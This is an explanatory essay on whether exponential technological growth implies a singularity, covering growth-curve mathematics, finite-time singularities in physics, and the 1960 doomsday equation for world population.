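# Does exponential technological progress imply a singularity?

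## Exponential curves, vertical asymptotes and the argument from one to the other

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human life no longer resembles what came before. Most accounts centre on machine intelligence. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which Ulam wrote appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, coined the present term in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Writers have since used the word so loosely that *An overview of models of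 technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, from accelerating change to infinite progress.

Mathematicians used the word "singularity" before futurists did, for a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The most familiar case is a curve that rises to infinity at a definite place on the axis. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects to the futurists' use of the word because it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite amount of time. A reader who takes that implication literally gets a four-line argument.

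1. Technological progress is exponential.
2. An exponential curve, carried far enough, reaches infinity.
3. A curve that reaches infinity has a singular point.
4. Therefore a singularity will come.

Few people who write about the singularity would endorse the argument in this form, and Sandberg doubts that many of them find infinite progress plausible. It is still a useful starting point because simple mathematics can settle much of it without any data. Whether line 4 follows depends on what "reaches infinity" means, and that depends on the kind of curve.

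### Functions, singular points and three growth curves

A function gives exactly one output for each input in its domain, the set of permitted inputs. The domain of 1/x contains every number except 0, because division by zero is undefined, and 0 is a singular point of the function. A singular point can also lie inside the domain. The absolute value |x| equals 0 at x = 0 but has a sharp corner there, though arguments about growth concern infinities rather than corners. Let A(t) be some measure of technology at time t. If A(t) rises past every level as t approaches a date T, the graph has a vertical asymptote at T and the model has no value for that date. T is then called a finite-time singularity.

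Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The amount added in each short interval is proportional to the amount already there. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% compound interest a year and doubles about every 70 years, whether it holds ten dollars or ten million.

Logistic growth starts almost as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) explains it with a pair of sheep on an island. The flock grows exponentially while food is plentiful. As it nears the number the island can feed, competition for food slows the growth, and the flock settles at about that number. The equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where dA/dt is the rate at which A changes at a given moment, k is a positive constant and K is the ceiling. The term in brackets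 is close to 1 while A is small and falls to 0 as A approaches K.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Sornette and Cauwels illustrate this with a population of two that grows at 2% a year and whose growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.33, the third 8.66, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... equals 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years, and the calculation cannot continue past that point.

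Felten likewise states that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink towards zero. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the doubling times must also shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If successive doublings took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the doubling time would shrink towards zero, but the sum would grow without limit and the quantity would never become infinite.

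### The power-law family

A single equation covers many kinds of growth, including the exponential and the hyperbola:

dA/dt = kA^r

The exponent r measures how strongly the present level of A feeds back into its growth. Doubling A multiplies the rate of change by 2^r. The table gives the outcome for several values of r, with A starting at 1 and k = 0.07, so every curve initially grows at 7% a year.

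| r | Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by | In the long run A(t) grows like | Year in which A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | √t | never |
| 0 | 1 | t | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | t² | never |
| 1 | 2 | e^(0.07t) | never |
| 1.1 | 2.14 | 1/(T − t)^10 | 142.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/(T − t) | 14.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/√(T − t) | 7.1 |

Below r = 1, growth is slower than exponential, and the doubling time lengthens as A rises. Above r = 1, growth is hyperbolic, and with these starting values A becomes infinite after T = 1/(0.07(r − 1)) years. T increases as r falls towards 1. It is more than 1,400 years at r = 1.01, and A never becomes infinite at r = 1.

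Exponential growth is therefore the borderline case, and it does not produce a singularity. Some economists have chosen it for that reason, to keep singularities out of their models, whereas the four-line argument tries to derive a singularity from the same curve. Sandberg reports an argument that a plausible history of knowledge should neither become infinite at a finite future date, which excludes r above 1, nor start from zero at a finite past date, which excludes r below 1. Only the exponential meets both conditions. Sandberg does not accept the argument, because a model can describe a stretch of history well without holding for all time.

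### A test for any growth law

Nothing obliges growth to follow a power law. Suppose only that the rate of change depends on the present level in some way, dA/dt = f(A). The test for a finite-time singularity, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out for models of self-improving AI, comes from asking how long the climb takes. A small step upward of height dA, made at speed f(A), takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total:

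T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite after that much time; otherwise, A is finite at every date. The test also requires f(A) to stay above zero at every higher level of A, because A never passes a level at which growth stops. The logistic curve fails this requirement because its rate of change falls to zero at K.

If f(A) = A, the time needed to climb from A₀ to a higher level M is ln M − ln A₀, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time. If f(A) = A², the time is 1/A₀ − 1/M, which approaches 1/A₀ as M grows, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. For this to happen, f(A) must rise faster than A, but rising slightly faster is not always enough. With f(A) = A log A, which is associated with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite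 at every date.

### Two quantities that start at 7%

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 7% a year. One keeps that growth rate forever, so it follows e^(0.07t). The other has a growth rate proportional to its size (the case r = 2), so it follows 1/(1 − 0.07t).

| Year | Exponential, e^(0.07t) | Hyperbola, 1/(1 − 0.07t) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 3.33 |
| 14 | 2.66 | 50 |
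| 15 | 2.86 | −20 |

After five years the two differ by about 8%. By year 10 the hyperbola is growing at 23% a year, and by year 14, when it stands at 50, at 350% a year. The denominator 1 − 0.07t reaches zero at t = 14.29, and there the formula has no value. In year 15 the denominator is negative and the formula returns −20, which means nothing. No quantity has climbed through infinity and come out below zero; someone has put a number into a formula outside the stretch of time for which it describes growth from 1. Sornette and Cauwels, who plot a similar pair of curves, simply set the hyperbola to zero after its singular date, because the model has no solution there. (Whether a law can say anything about the world at a point where it is undefined is a separate objection, and physics has the best-studied cases.)

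The curves differ more sharply in how long they take to reach a given height. The exponential takes 98.7 years to reach 1,000, another 98.7 to reach a million, and the same again for every further factor of a thousand. The hyperbola reaches 1,000 after 14.27 years, then goes from 1,000 to infinity in about five days.

The four-line argument fails because the phrase "reaches infinity" changes meaning between premises. Premise 2 is true only in the sense that for every level, however high, there is a date by which the exponential has passed it. A singularity requires a single date by which the curve has passed every level, which the hyperbola has but the exponential does not. Even if each of the three premises is true in some sense, no single meaning of the phrase makes them all true.

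### The exponential's singular point, and its apparent wall

There is one respectable sense in which an exponential does have a singularity. It comes from complex analysis, the study of functions whose inputs are complex numbers, of the form x + iy with i the square root of −1. These numbers fill a plane, and mathematicians add to the plane one extra point, the point at infinity, which one approaches by moving ever further from zero in any direction. The function e^z is smooth everywhere in the plane itself. Its only singular point is the point at infinity. Along the positive real axis e^z grows without limit; along the negative real axis it shrinks to zero; along the imaginary axis it circles for ever at a distance of 1 from zero. No one value, finite or infinite, fits all these approaches, and mathematicians call such a point an essential singularity. (This happens to be von Neumann's phrase,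 or Ulam's, whether or not either man meant it technically.)

But the point at infinity does not correspond to a date, because every date is a finite real number. The logistic curve's singular points don't correspond to dates either, since they all lie at non-real complex values of t. The hyperbola's singular point, at 14.29, is a real number and so does correspond to a date.

An exponential can look as if it has a vertical asymptote when plotted on a linear scale, because it stays nearly flat for a long while and then rises steeply near the right-hand edge. A plot of e^(0.07t) over 100 years, for example, looks nearly vertical by the end, where it reaches about 1,100. If the same chart is extended to 200 years, the curve reaches 1.2 million. The value at year 100 is now less than a thousandth of the chart's height, and the near-vertical part has moved to year 200. The writer Kevin Kelly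 argued against Kurzweil in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that the near-vertical part appears wherever the chart happens to stop, so a person could have drawn an imminent singularity at almost any time in history. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and said he had never meant a point of infinity. He meant that steady growth becomes transformative once it reaches certain levels, which does not require an asymptote.

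### Why short records do not settle the first premise

Premise 1 is an empirical claim. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015) calls the popular habit of describing any growth as exponential unjustified, since many other kinds exist. Felten thought that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Felten's essay, writing that over the long run population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. If Christiano is right about the long record, premise 1 is false of it, but this helps the case for a finite-time singularity, which faster-than-exponential growth can produce and exponential growth can't.

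In principle, the curves are easy to tell apart. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, while the reciprocal of a hyperbola is a straight line that falls to zero at the singular date. In the example above, the reciprocals are 0.65, 0.30 and 0.02 in years 5, 10 and 14. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) recommends both tests, provided the data are good and cover a sufficiently large range.

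The condition is hard to meet. Suppose an observer has only the first five years of the 7% hyperbola and fits an exponential to them. With a growth rate of 8.6%, the exponential matches the hyperbola at the start and in year 5, and the two never differ by more than 2.4% in between. A measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. Yet by year 14 the exponential has reached 3.3 and the hyperbola 50.

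The logistic curve is even harder to distinguish from an exponential. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes that an exponential approximates it well while the quantity is far below its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 and the same 7% start, the logistic curve reaches 2.83 in year 15 and the exponential 2.86, a gap of less than 1%. An observer could not tell from those fifteen years whether the ceiling was 100 or 10,000, or whether there was one at all. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* asserts that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve, but even if that is true, it does not tell us when the curve will bend.

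Epidemic forecasters often face this problem. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that one cannot forecast an epidemic's turning point with certainty while it is still spreading. The difficulty persisted in artificial data that contained no errors, so better measurement alone would not remove it. Early growth may not even be exponential. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease* (2015) estimated a growth exponent of 0.5 for measles in London in early 1948, well below the 1 that exponential growth requires.

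Data can distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth once the growth rate has changed a great deal. Sornette and Cauwels show this with the price of Bitcoin before its fall in late November 2013. The best-fitting exponential, at almost 700% a year, was much too steep for most of the period and too shallow at the end, while a hyperbola followed the whole rise. The difference was clearest in the final climb, shortly before the growth stopped.

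Models fitted to long records of economic output also disagree. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described world product since two million B.C. as a combination of three exponential modes. Sandberg gives their doubling times as 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years and reports that a hyperbola fitted worse. Roodman (2026) fitted a model with random shocks to the long history of gross world product and found an explosion almost inevitable, with 2047 as the median year. Both studies join estimates for prehistory to modern statistics, and their results depend a good deal on which family of curves the modeller allows.

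There is a shorter version of the same dispute about AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. It fits an exponential curve to the results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's data and forecast a plateau in the near future, whereas METR's curve keeps rising. The S-shaped model fitted the past data better, but according to the paper the comparison is not rigorous, because that model also had more parameters.

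## Singularities in physics and the objection that a law does not hold where it is undefined

The four-line argument fails for exponentials, but some models of technology do follow curves with a vertical asymptote. These models are undefined at the singular date, so it is hard to see how anyone could use them to predict what will happen then. Physicists have faced this problem for over a century. Quantum theory replaced the law under which atoms should collapse, and a change of coordinates removed the infinity at the edge of a black hole. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about the infinity at its centre.

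### The atom that should have collapsed

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford concluded that an atom has a small, positively charged nucleus, and the natural model had electrons circling it as planets circle the sun. But an electron on a circular path is accelerating, and in classical electrodynamics an accelerating charge radiates energy. The electron therefore drops to a smaller orbit, where the nucleus pulls harder, so it accelerates more and radiates faster. For hydrogen the orbit's radius R shrinks at the rate

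dR/dt = −4e⁴/(3m²c³R²)

where e is the electron's charge, m its mass and c the speed of light. The solution is R = R₁(1 − t/T)^(1/3), which starts at R₁ and reaches zero at time T. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) puts T at 1.56 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds for an electron that starts at the normal radius of a hydrogen atom. Halfway through the fall the electron would still be at 79% of its starting distance. With a thousandth of the time left it would be at a tenth.

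This is a hyperbolic finite-time singularity. With A = 1/R, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA⁴, which belongs to the power-law family with exponent 4. At time T, the attraction between the electron and the nucleus is infinite and the equation is undefined.

Quantum mechanics explains why atoms do not collapse. As Crowther (2025) describes in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, the theory drops the picture of an electron travelling round the nucleus and allows the electron only certain energy levels, so the atom emits energy in packets. At the lowest level, the electron's average distance from the nucleus is still above zero. Niels Bohr's earlier model, from 1913, avoided the collapse by permitting only certain orbits, but *Symmetries and the fundamental forces of Nature II* (2015) points out that well-defined orbits of any kind contradict quantum mechanics.

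Classical electrodynamics describes a radio antenna very well, but it fails for the hydrogen atom. It predicts that the electron will radiate and fall into the nucleus, yet an atom at its lowest level does not radiate at all, so the fall never begins. The law therefore stops holding somewhere between the scale of the antenna and that of the atom, a long way from R = 0.

### The infinity at Schwarzschild's horizon

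In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a solution of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, for the space around a spherical mass. The solution contains the factor 1 − Rₛ/R, where Rₛ is a length proportional to the mass, about 3 kilometres for the sun. One term divides by this factor, so the solution is undefined at R = Rₛ, and it is also undefined at R = 0. If all the mass lies inside Rₛ, the object is a black hole. The sphere at Rₛ is its event horizon, and no light escapes from inside it.

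The infinity at the horizon comes from the choice of clock. Schwarzschild's time coordinate matches a clock very far away. A light ray heading inward takes a time of dR/(c(1 − Rₛ/R)) by that clock to cover a small distance dR, and the total time to reach Rₛ is infinite. Someone who falls in from rest far away reaches the horizon in a finite time by her own watch, with R shrinking at the rate c√(Rₛ/R). For a black hole of the sun's mass, she falls from 30 kilometres to the horizon in about a fifth of a millisecond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) notes that she would find nothing unusual as she crossed, while a distant observer would see her watch run ever slower and her image freeze just above the horizon.

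Mercator's map does something similar to the North Pole, which lies infinitely far up the map although people have walked to it. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that disappears when one measures the same thing on another scale. Georges Lemaître recognised in 1933 that Schwarzschild's horizon was a case of it, and in 1960 Martin Kruskal published coordinates that run smoothly through the horizon. (Some infinities in measures of AI capability raise the same suspicion.)

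No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre, because the reading on her watch does not depend on how anyone labels events. By that watch, she reaches R = 0 about 7 microseconds after crossing the horizon, and on the way the tidal force, the difference between the pull on her head and the pull on her feet, grows without limit.

### Paths that end

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the centre is not a point with infinite density, because a thing needs a well-behaved geometry around it to have a location, and a singularity is a failure of that geometry. Specialists therefore define a singularity by paths. A path is the unbroken series of events in the life of a particle or an observer, and it is incomplete if it stops after a finite time and cannot be extended. Cutting a hole in a spacetime, as in a sheet of paper, would also produce incomplete paths, so the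 definition first requires the spacetime to be as large as it can be. Such a spacetime is singular if it contains at least one path of finite length (in a technical sense of length) that has no continuation.

Such a path does not end at a point in spacetime, because if it did, it could be extended through that point. Several physicists have tried to add end points, but in their constructions the added points often lie arbitrarily close to every other point in spacetime, so the Big Bang would be arbitrarily close to every event. Curiel argues in *The Analysis of Singular Spacetimes* that the idea of missing points has insurmountable problems. The Big Bang also shows how time labels can mislead. No event occurs at "time zero", and if cosmologists used the logarithm of cosmic time instead, this imaginary first moment would be at minus infinity, although the amount of past time any clock could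 have measured would be unchanged.

In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that these endings do not depend on a perfectly spherical collapse. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sets out the proof. It begins with a trapped surface, a closed surface so deep in a gravitational field that even the light rays leaving it outward draw together. Let B be the rate at which neighbouring rays converge. If energy is never negative, gravity can only focus light, and B obeys

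dB/dλ ≥ B²/2

where λ measures progress along a ray. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, and it drives B to infinity by the time λ reaches 2/B₀, where B₀ is the starting value. That infinity is harmless in itself, because it only means that neighbouring rays cross, as they do at the focus of a lens. The trouble comes from a contradiction. If every ray ran on to its crossing point, the region that light from the surface can reach would have a finite, closed boundary. Penrose assumed that space is infinite and that the state of the world at one time fixes everything later, and under those assumptions no such boundary can exist. At least one ray must therefore end.

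Romero reads the theorem as a proof that certain models of spacetime are incomplete, and he concludes that a singularity is a feature of a model and not a thing in the world. The theorem does not establish that anything becomes infinite where the ray ends.

Whether this counts as a failure of general relativity is disputed. The philosopher John Earman, whose argument Crowther reports, points out that the theory's equations hold at every point of spacetime, because no path reaches a point where the equations fail. He also answers the complaint that the theory can't describe what came before the Big Bang. If no path extends through the Big Bang, "before" has no meaning in the theory, and if some path does, the theory can describe what came before.

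Most physicists still expect the theory to fail near the centre, for a reason that doesn't depend on the singularity itself. As Crowther and De Haro (2021) explain in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, a quantum theory of gravity should add small corrections to Einstein's equations. The size of these corrections relative to the main term is proportional to ℓ² times the curvature of spacetime, where ℓ is the length at which quantum effects matter. Curvature increases without limit near the centre, so the corrections eventually exceed the main term and the old solution no longer applies. Crowther and De Haro also describe physicists who would remove the singularities without quantum gravity, who would keep them as genuine predictions, or who see no significance in them.

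### Hut's essay on technology

The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, applies the lesson of these cases to technology. He holds that new laws or regularities will set in whenever a prediction leads to division by zero. Nobody treated the collapse of atoms as a realistic forecast. Hut says that when physicists speak of the singularity in a black hole, they use the word as shorthand for an unknown core that a better theory will describe without infinities. Outsiders take the shorthand literally, and he thinks talk of a technological singularity repeats their mistake. He grants that technologies have grown exponentially for surprisingly long periods, but says one can't extend an exponential beyond its range of validity. His example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which he described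 in 2017 as already saturating.

Hut is more certain about black holes than the physics justifies. Earman objects to the comparison with the atom on two grounds. The prediction that atoms would collapse came from combining Rutherford's model with electrodynamics, not from a single well-confirmed theory. The existence of solid matter also refuted that prediction at once, whereas no observation conflicts with general relativity in that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, results by Aron Wall raise serious problems for the hope that quantum effects will remove the singularities.

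For technology, the bigger difficulty is that the essay conflates two objections. The first, a logical one, is that a law does not apply outside its domain, so nobody can infer from dA/dt = kA² that A will be infinite at T. This objection needs no data and holds for any quantity. But it excludes only the date T itself, and the 7% hyperbola has already passed 1,000 by then, so someone who accepts the objection can still expect a thousandfold rise within fifteen years.

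The other objection is the empirical one that shortages, costs or physical limits will slow growth well before the singular date. This would defeat the forecast of a thousandfold rise, but the critic has to show with evidence what will slow the growth and that it will do so before the rise reaches a thousandfold.

### The reply that the model only has to fit for a while

Sandberg complains that people have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assume a "singularity" must involve a mathematical infinity. He replies that a model with a finite-time singularity may fit present or near-future growth accurately even if factors outside the model prevent the infinity. Ord adds that a hyperbola can fit for a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. If growth stops at a ceiling of 1,000, the 7% hyperbola stops fitting decades before the 7% exponential would, but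 both cover the same range.

Ord also suggests that the singular date T could be read as a time before which something outside the model must take over, much as physicists often treat an infinity as a sign of where a model must break down. The infinity then marks a regime change, or switch to different dynamics. Johansen and Sornette read their model of world population this way.

This is a sound answer to the logical objection. It also implies that if the quantity must stay finite, the fitted law has to fail by T. We can use the physical cases to test how much more we can infer from T, because there we know, or have a standard estimate of, where the old law fails. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge, the strength of the interaction rises very slowly with energy, and Crowther gives 10²⁸⁶ electronvolts as the estimated energy at which it becomes infinite. Physicists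 usually ignore this infinity because a broader theory that includes the weak nuclear force takes over at around 10¹¹ electronvolts, an energy that accelerators reach routinely.

| Law | Where it becomes infinite | Where other physics takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Classical atom | 1.56 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds after the start | at the start |
| General relativity, fall into a black hole of the sun's mass | about 7 microseconds after the horizon | roughly the last 10⁻⁴³ seconds, if ℓ is the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) |
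| Quantum electrodynamics | 10²⁸⁶ electronvolts | about 10¹¹ electronvolts |

In each row, the law can hold no further than the singular point. If the usual expectation is right, the black hole's singular point is close to where the law fails, but for the atom and for electrodynamics the singular point is useless as a guide to where the law fails. Nobody could have told from the old equations alone how close the singular point was to the actual failure.

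The classical equations also could not be used to work out what would replace them. The radius of the hydrogen atom depends on Planck's constant, which is not in the classical law of collapse. The only length that can be formed from that law's constants, e²/mc², is about 19,000 times smaller than the atom.

Growth models also allow different outcomes after a hyperbolic phase. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and resources interact and growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run short first, population levels off and probably declines. If population becomes large while resources last, growth turns double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. The early hyperbola is the same in both cases. A regime change may therefore bring a decline, a plateau or a further boom, and predicting "the singularity" is not very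 informative if the term covers all three.

The accuracy of the predicted date T depends on the fit. Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 1.05 doubles the time to T, and short or noisy records can easily leave the exponent uncertain by that much.

### Exponential trends have no undefined date

Both the logical objection and the reply on behalf of singular models assume a curve that is undefined at some date T. An exponential has a value at every date, so if technological progress really is exponential, the logical objection does not apply. Hut's argument from division by zero therefore does not apply to Moore's law, the one trend in technology that he names. Only his remark about range of validity does, and that is the empirical objection. The reply does not apply either, because an exponential has no date by which other dynamics must take over.

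An exponential curve has no upper limit of its own, so any limit to growth has to come from something else. Sandberg mentions two. Even a civilisation that spreads through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, so growth that needs material resources must eventually fall below any exponential. Physics also limits the information that a system of given size and energy can hold, to around 10⁴³ bits for one kilogram within a radius of one metre. A device of that size and mass that stores 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte, would reach the maximum in about 990 years if its capacity grew by 7% a year, and in about 200 years if it doubled every two years. The exponential function is still defined after that, but it gives more bits than such a device can store.

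## The 1960 doomsday equation for world population

World population followed a hyperbola for centuries, and the date on which that hyperbola reaches infinity has already passed. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors Mora and Amiot published *Doomsday* in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Unlike an exponential trend, their equation has a finite-time singularity, and its prediction can be checked against 66 years of later records.

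### The equation and its mechanism

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" starts from the equation for exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. This gives a logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

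Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans differ because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and as these grow, the population comes to act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population can then protect itself better and improve its living conditions, so a rises with N. The authors wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), with a₀ and k to be estimated from data. The growth equation becomes dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), which belongs to the power-law family with an exponent above 1. Its solution is

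N = K/(T − t)^k

where T is the singular date, which the authors named "doomsday", and K is a constant.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the curve by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The best fit had T = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, with a typical error of about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is nearly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time remaining before T.

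The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The fit had a margin of five and a half years on either side, which is too wide to single out a day.

### Projection and forecast

The article's subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has grown. The text goes further by expressing "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, so that people's great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". To prevent this, the authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was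 using the equation to draw attention to the problem.

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to object. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), their letters called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. Von Foerster's files show how hard it was to tell who was serious. The historian Alan MacEachern recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster wrote a withering answer to one letter, learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and hurried to revise his reply.

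In April 1962 the authors published another reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which is listed in the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population*. In a projection, demographers calculate what follows from stated assumptions. In a forecast, they also claim that the assumptions will hold. As a projection, the doomsday equation is simply a calculation, which later events can't refute. However, the statement about the next three generations is a forecast, so we can check it.

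### How long the curve held

The table compares the equation's values at the start of each year with recorded world population. The recorded figures in the first three rows come from a list of milestones in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001).

| Year | Equation (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Equation's average annual growth since previous row | Recorded average annual growth since previous row |
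|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 6.8% | 1.2% |

For about three decades the equation predicted population well, and if anything its predictions were too low. The economist Javier Birchenall writes in an October 2026 essay for *Science*, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), that hyperbolic growth outperformed conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987, Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

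World population fell below the equation's prediction in about 1993, halfway between the article's publication in 1960 and its predicted doomsday in 2026. SciTechDaily dates the shortfall from that year. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms (2010) finds that population was still slightly above the prediction in 1994, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

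The equation's failure shows up much sooner in growth rates than in population totals. The equation requires growth to speed up as population rises, but recorded growth slowed after the first interval in the table. Johansen and Sornette put the peak, 2.1% a year, in 1970. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed for Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts it in the early 1960s. On either date, the proposed mechanism had stopped working within about ten years of publication. The totals stayed close to the curve for another two decades because population was already ahead of it and still growing quickly, so in 1990 the totals alone still seemed to support the equation.

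Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that the forecast was based on a misunderstanding of where the growth had come from. The population grew because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because families started having many more. Death rates can only fall so far, which limits this source of growth, and parents tend to have fewer children once most survive. Birth rates also fell as people moved to cities, where children cost more and contribute less labour than on a farm, and as women gained access to education, paid work and contraception.

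The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily, so the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors wanted has happened. Population is still growing, partly because death rates have fallen too. The fall in birth rates probably had little to do with anything like a peoplo-stat. Some governments used coercion, notably China with its one-child policy and India with forced sterilisation, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it.

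Even if families had not become smaller, the population could not have followed the hyperbola to its singular date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that critics complained the equation ignored practical limits on how fast a population can increase. For a rough estimate of those limits, suppose every woman has six children, at an average age of 30, and all of them survive. Each generation is then three times as large as the last, so the population grows by 3.7% a year. The equation's growth rate is 0.99/(T − t), which passes 3.7% in about 2000. A year before doomsday it is 99%, so every woman and girl alive would have to bear about two children that year, even if nobody died.

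The equation gives absurd populations as the doomsday date approaches: 179 billion people a year before, 9 trillion a week before, and one person for every square metre of land about eleven hours before. After the date it gives no real value, because it requires raising a negative number to the power 0.990. If one rounds the exponent k to 1, the equation gives −1.4 trillion people for 1 January 2027 and −2.4 billion for the start of 2100.

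Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on 13 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). The world population was then about 8.3 billion.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The coalition argument does not specify how cooperation allows more people to live. The economist Michael Kremer offered a more explicit mechanism in 1993 in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which covers one million B.C. to 1990. In his model, a larger population produces more ideas, which in turn allow more people to live.

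Kremer first assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Everyone can use an invention without using it up, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. This gives (dA/dt)/A = gN, where A is the level of technology, N is the population, and g is a constant.

His other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population expands until it presses on the food supply. Let total output be AN^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is AN^(α−1). Whenever this exceeds what people need to subsist, population grows until it falls back to that level. Population therefore stays proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and its growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of technology:

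dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, almost exactly the exponent in the 1960 fit. If α is one half, for example, doubling technology lets the land support four times as many people, who then improve technology four times as fast.

Kremer found that over most of history the growth rate of population did rise roughly in proportion to its size. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If larger populations innovate faster, the largest region should have ended up with the most advanced technology, and the smallest with the least. When European ships reconnected the regions after 1500, their levels of technology followed roughly that order.

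The model also helps to explain why the hyperbola ended. Better technology increases population only as long as people respond to higher incomes by raising more surviving children. Kremer allowed for the opposite response at high incomes, and in that version population growth eventually slows. This is a fair description of the period since the 1960s, when much of the extra output went into higher incomes and families became smaller. It does not follow that the flow of ideas has slowed. (Some later growth models keep the loop going with capital or machines in place of people.)

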